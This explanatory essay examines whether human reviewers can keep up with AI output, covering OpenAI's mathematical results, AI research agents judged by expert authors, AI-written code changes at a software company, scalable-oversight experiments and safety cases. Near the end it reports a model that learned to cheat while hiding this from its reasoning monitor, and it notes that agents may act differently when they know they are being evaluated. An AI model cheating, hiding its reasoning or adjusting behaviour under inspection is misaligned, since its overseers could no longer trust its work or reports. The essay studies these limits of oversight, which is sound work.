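Reviewers cannot find errors in a paper they cannot read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague's attempt to read OpenAI's manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also asked one of OpenAI's public models about the release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right or wrong,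 and a reader who needs a model's help with the paper cannot easily tell which.

Other faults are outside the scope of any proof checker. When OpenAI released ten results in August, all with Lean proofs, experts found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI's press release had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, a claim that Lean could not check.

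OpenAI has also not published the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, though Sutherland thinks it should. Without them, mathematicians can't learn which kinds of problems the model tends to get wrong, and so which of its apparent successes to check most carefully.

### Research and code without a proof checker

Most AI work has no equivalent of Lean. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted reviewers who could judge such work well, so they chose people who had already answered the same question. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data an AI model was built for.

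An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task by itself, worked on each question without access to the researchers' findings. The agents ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference.

The agents did almost all the engineering themselves and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

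An ordinary reviewer might not have caught all of this. Conference reviewers have a few hours, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. Their reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, had their own answers to compare it with and were co-authors of the study, all of which could have made them harsher. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the scores may be out of date. But the study also shows that a reliable judgement took an expert who had spent months on the same question.

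Software companies cannot give every change that kind of attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the program.

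The company roughly reached the goal in ten months. By then, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
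| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares hide how much unreviewed code the company was accepting. If the number of pull requests before the increase is 1, the number that no human reviewed was roughly:

before: 1 × (1 − 0.89) = 0.11

April 2026: 3.1 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.99

This is about nine times as many. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests that people at the company reviewed also more than doubled, but the reviewers could not keep up.

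The share of code changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat or declined slightly, which suggests that AI review caught enough of the obvious faults. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that the code is sound, because reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. A weakness can also stay hidden for years, as one did at Champlain Towers South.

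Similar changes are appearing in the software that AI research depends on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Among changes that showed no sign of AI, about 80 percent were reviewed by someone other than the author, and this share held steady throughout the study. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

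### Whether AI can help a weaker reviewer

If people cannot keep up, they can ask other AI systems to help. In one encouraging example, AI searches of the 50 Lean translations found errors that careful people had missed. The team could then confirm each one, since confirming a specific error is usually much easier than finding it.

Other tests have had worse results. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker language models as overseers of stronger ones in four games. It estimated that when the stronger model led by 400 points on a rating scale of general ability, oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate game but only 10 percent in a game where the overseer had to detect a flaw planted in computer code. The games are artificial contests in which the stronger model is trying to win, so the results apply more to a system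 that works against its reviewer than to one that makes honest mistakes.

Honest mistakes can also get past several AI reviewers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted a manuscript on a 2022 conjecture and Codex, another OpenAI product, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Because closely related systems may miss the same errors, three clean reviews from them are not three independent opinions.

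The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also had AI reviewers. Their built-in reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Because both papers were poor, the experiment cannot show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

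### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A company that releases a general-purpose AI system has to predict how it will behave across a huge range of uses. Some researchers want developers to support that prediction with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Its Building Safety Act 2022 requires a safety case report for occupied higher-risk blocks of flats.

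Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), describe four arguments that a developer could make:

- the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe
- outside controls would stop it from doing so
- it is capable but would behave safely anyway
- credible AI advisers have judged it safe

Evaluators can test the argument that a system is unable to do anything dangerous fairly directly, by trying hard to get it to do so. Developers can no longer make that argument as their systems become more capable. They then have to rely on controls or on predictions of behaviour, which are harder to test. An argument based on the judgment of AI advisers still depends on whether those advisers are reliable.

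The developer writes its own safety case, so it may present its evidence too favourably. An outside evaluator can correct for this only with enough access to repeat the important tests. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland making this point about mathematics. He said people should treat OpenAI's claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as "unverified" until they can use the model themselves.

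In some places, the law requires little more than disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use any. A building official, by contrast, can refuse a permit until a reviewer the official accepts has examined the design.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

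In mathematics, OpenAI has mostly chosen its own reviewers. On October 26 it announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine the disproof. They are unpaid, signed no secrecy agreement, and stated publicly that their involvement does not certify the result. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately at their request.

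This arrangement is fairly strong because the reviewers have no fee to lose, two of them know the hypothesis as well as anyone, and other experts can check the same files. But unpaid volunteers have no obligation to finish and may not be available for the next result.

OpenAI, by contrast, is withholding the 1,147-page proof of its physics result while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The company says its model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. One member, Michael Douglas of Harvard, had welcomed the October manuscripts as the start of a new era. He may still be strict, but outsiders cannot check the committee's judgement until they see the proof.

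The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) works independently at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, though it began at OpenAI's request. A day before the announcement, it had advised companies against choosing which mathematicians see a result first. It argued that this gives mathematicians unequal access, uses the reputations of those chosen, and may be biased. It recommended that companies use repositories they don't control, provide formal proofs, and disclose how they selected the problems.

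OpenAI followed some of AGMAI's advice on the 722 manuscripts. It published them with estimates of the total computing used and the number of problems attempted, but left out the prompts and the computing time for individual problems, as Engadget notes. AGMAI says its involvement does not validate the results.

Los Angeles's review panels work for the city, while the designer of the Miami bridge hired its own reviewer. OpenAI's arrangements fall between the two, since the company picks the reviewers but, at least for the hypothesis, does not pay them or restrict what they can say. No public body had to approve any of the results before publication. The closest equivalent to a building authority is the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. It has said that the problem is "apparently" solved, and Mediafax reports that the institute's rules require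 it to deliberate for a long time before accepting a solution.

Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its account of the August results, that it had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". An engineer of record makes a similar promise by sealing a drawing. But Missouri could revoke the licences of the Hyatt Regency's engineers, whereas a company that publishes a wrong proof mainly risks its reputation.

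### Where the comparison with buildings fails

Structures obey physical laws that engineers know well. A steel rod that holds a certain load in the laboratory will hold about the same load in a hotel, and an engineer can calculate the force in it before anyone builds the hotel. Nobody has comparable equations for predicting what a large AI system will do on a new task, so a reviewer of its work has less basis for judgment than even the reviewers of the first core-only towers had.

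An AI system, unlike a building, can also change its behaviour when it is inspected. The model in OpenAI's monitoring experiment learned to cheat without leaving signs of it in its reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, and list this as a limitation because it could have affected the agents' behaviour. They add that tests are increasingly hard to hide from capable models. People do adapt to building reviews, as Celotex did with its test wall, but a reviewer who finds out can retest the wall and trust the result.

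Reviewers of AI work have some advantages over building reviewers. OpenAI withdrew three wrong papers in a day, and the errors could have harmed only people who had relied on them, whereas Surfside's building department could not take back a tower that had already been built. A mathematician can also check a formal proof completely, and no engineer can do that for a building.

The volume of work is the biggest practical difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a referee needs 40 hours to examine a manuscript properly and works 1,800 hours a year:

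722 × 40 = 28,880 hours ≈ 16 years

OpenAI's model needed the equivalent of about three hours of computing per result, or roughly 1,100 hours for all 372 families. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. Even mathematicians who welcome the results have to choose which ones to read, and it's possible that nobody will look closely at the rest.

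The capacity to check AI work can grow along with the output. A city that receives ten times as many plans needs roughly ten times as many plan checkers, who take years to train, but the proof checker Lean can verify ten times as many proofs with more computers. Translating proofs into Lean used to be the slow part, but AI is getting better at it. By October 2, 2026, an AI system called Axiom Prover had formalised proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems in the Annals dataset. AI reviewers such as OSVerify can also read papers that haven't been translated into Lean.

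This reply is convincing for mathematical claims that can be stated clearly. People may well come to require a formal proof before taking a long AI-written proof seriously, and they would then check a page or two of definitions and theorems instead of hundreds of pages of argument. The reply is much weaker for the work that He and Kirgis and their colleagues studied. Nobody at the software company had written a formal statement of everything its programs should do, and no formula defines a good research paper. AI reviewers can read as much of that work as AI produces, but experts who already know the answer must, for now, first measure how often those reviewers are right.
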